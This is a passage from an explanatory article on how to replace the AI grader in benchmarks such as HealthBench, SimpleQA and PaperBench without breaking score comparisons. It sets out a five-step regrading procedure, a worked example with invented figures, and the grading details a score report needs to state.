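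SimpleQA scores need a smaller allowance for a change of grader, because the benchmark's graders make fewer errors. In OpenAI's frozen table, o3 leads o1 by 49.4% to 42.6%, and that lead should hold under any competent grader. The one-point gap between o1 and GPT-4.1 (41.6%) is within random error. PaperBench scores need a larger allowance. Chen and colleagues' best system scored 33.7% with GPT-5.4 as the grader, and nobody has published how GPT-5.4 would grade the attempts that o3-mini graded in 2025.

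### How to replace a grader

A careful replacement takes five steps:

1. Save the tested models' responses, along with the old grader's verdicts and explanations. New responses would add their own random variation, and the saved verdicts remain usable after the old grader is withdrawn.
2. Mark the saved responses with the new grader and, if possible, once more with the old one, without changing the prompt. The differences between the old grader's two runs show how much is noise. Its size varies by model: in repeated runs on HealthBench, Han and Kim found that GPT-6 Luna changed 8.6% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 none.
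3. Calculate the shift separately for each model and each type of criterion, and list every change in rank. For HealthBench, this should use averages before the limit at zero. GPT-4o's published 0.0% on HealthBench Hard could be hiding a negative average, and with it part of any shift.
4. Have people label a sample of the verdicts without knowing which grader gave which. Verdicts on which the graders disagree are the most informative, because only those can move a score. The sample also needs some on which they agree, since both can be wrong, as the physicians' higher scores in *MedRealMM* suggest.
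5. Publish the old and new scores side by side for every regraded model, and compare later models only with the new ones.

Hisada and colleagues set their rules for choosing a grader before they compared the candidates, so they could not pick one because they liked its results. A candidate passed only if the 95% interval for the difference between its macro F1 and the best candidate's ruled out a shortfall of 0.03 or more. Among those that passed, they preferred a model that ran on their own computers, because nobody can withdraw such a model and they can still use it to regrade old responses years later.

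In an invented example of what can go wrong, models A and B are each graded on 1,000 equally weighted criteria, and the old grader gives A 60% and B 57%.

Suppose the old grader scores model A at 60% and model B at 57%, and the first candidate to replace it scores both 4 points lower, at 56% and 53%. The ranking and the 3-point gap are unchanged, so the shift does no harm as long as everyone uses the new scores. But if a new model, C, scores 58% with the new grader and someone compares that with A's old 60%, C will look worse than A, even though it scores 2 points higher when the new grader is used for both.

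Adding 4 points to C's score can replace regrading A and B only if the shift would be the same for C as for A and B. In the Inspect Evals results, the shift ranged from +6 for the weakest model to −9.5 for the strongest, and a new model is often stronger than all the old ones.

A second candidate shifts the two scores unevenly:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader's score | 60.0% | 57.0% |
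| Verdicts changed from met to not met | 80 | 50 |
| Verdicts changed from not met to met | 20 | 40 |
| New grader's score | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Disputed verdicts on which people agree with the old grader | 75 | 60 |
| Disputed verdicts on which people agree with the new grader | 25 | 30 |

B now leads by 2 points. The scores alone can't show which ranking is right, but people can find out which grader is more accurate by labeling only the 190 verdicts on which the graders disagree. They agree with the old grader on 135 and with the new one on 55. The old grader is therefore more accurate by 4 percentage points over all 2,000 verdicts, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.6 to 5.4.

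The labels can also correct the scores. Suppose the human labels show that 65 of A's disputed criteria and 40 of B's are met. Both graders marked another 520 criteria as met for each model, so if those verdicts are right, A's score is 58.5% and B's is 56.0%. A is then the better model, and the new grader should not replace the old one. The new grader's score for B is correct only because its 30 false fails and 30 false passes cancel out.

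### What a score report should state

Readers can judge whether two scores are comparable only if both reports describe the grading in enough detail.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the grader and date of grading | One name can cover several models. OpenAI's frozen table lists three versions of GPT-4o |
| Reasoning level and randomness settings | Low reasoning reduced Qwen3.8-27B's macro F1 from 0.851 to 0.820 |
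| Full grading prompt | The official HealthBench prompt and the plain criteria gave macro F1 scores of 0.619 and 0.681 |
| Treatment of invalid replies from the grader | Counting them as not attempted, leaving them out and trying again can give different scores |
| Subset, number of responses and any length adjustment | o3 scored 59.8% on HealthBench and 31.6% on HealthBench Hard |
| How the researchers accessed the tested model | Identical prompts scored 3.4 points higher on average through developers' programming interfaces than in their chatbots, as Wang and colleagues found |
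| Agreement with people, for this grader and prompt | A figure for GPT-4.1 doesn't apply to its replacement |

The Japanese study by Hisada and colleagues is a good model because it gives the exact version of OpenAI's code it started from and describes its one structural change to the prompt, which was to move the conversation and the criterion to the end. It also includes a digital fingerprint of each version of the prompt, so anyone can check whether they have the same text. If the grader returned an invalid reply, the program retried up to ten times. If the retries failed, it left the response out of the model's score instead of counting the criterion as not met. A table lists the version, settings and dates for every tested model and both main graders.

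Even the way a request is sent to the grader can matter. Han and Kim required graders to reply in a fixed format. One of Google's settings for enforcing that format worked in all 20 test requests sent individually but in none of the 20 sent as a batch, a cheaper way to submit many requests at once. The fault appeared only with a more complicated format, so a simple check had missed it.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed when comparing models, and report the scoring method. It cites METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. When METR expanded its task set and switched evaluation software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. Regrading old responses applies the same principle to a change of grader, and takes less compute because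 the tested models don't have to run again.

The guidance is much more specific about the tested system than about the grader. Its closing list of what evaluation standards should require includes the tested model's reasoning setting, tools and safeguards, and the number of tokens and attempts it was allowed. "Scoring method" could cover the grader's version, prompt and settings, but the guidance doesn't mention them explicitly, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still publish a HealthBench score that others can't reproduce.
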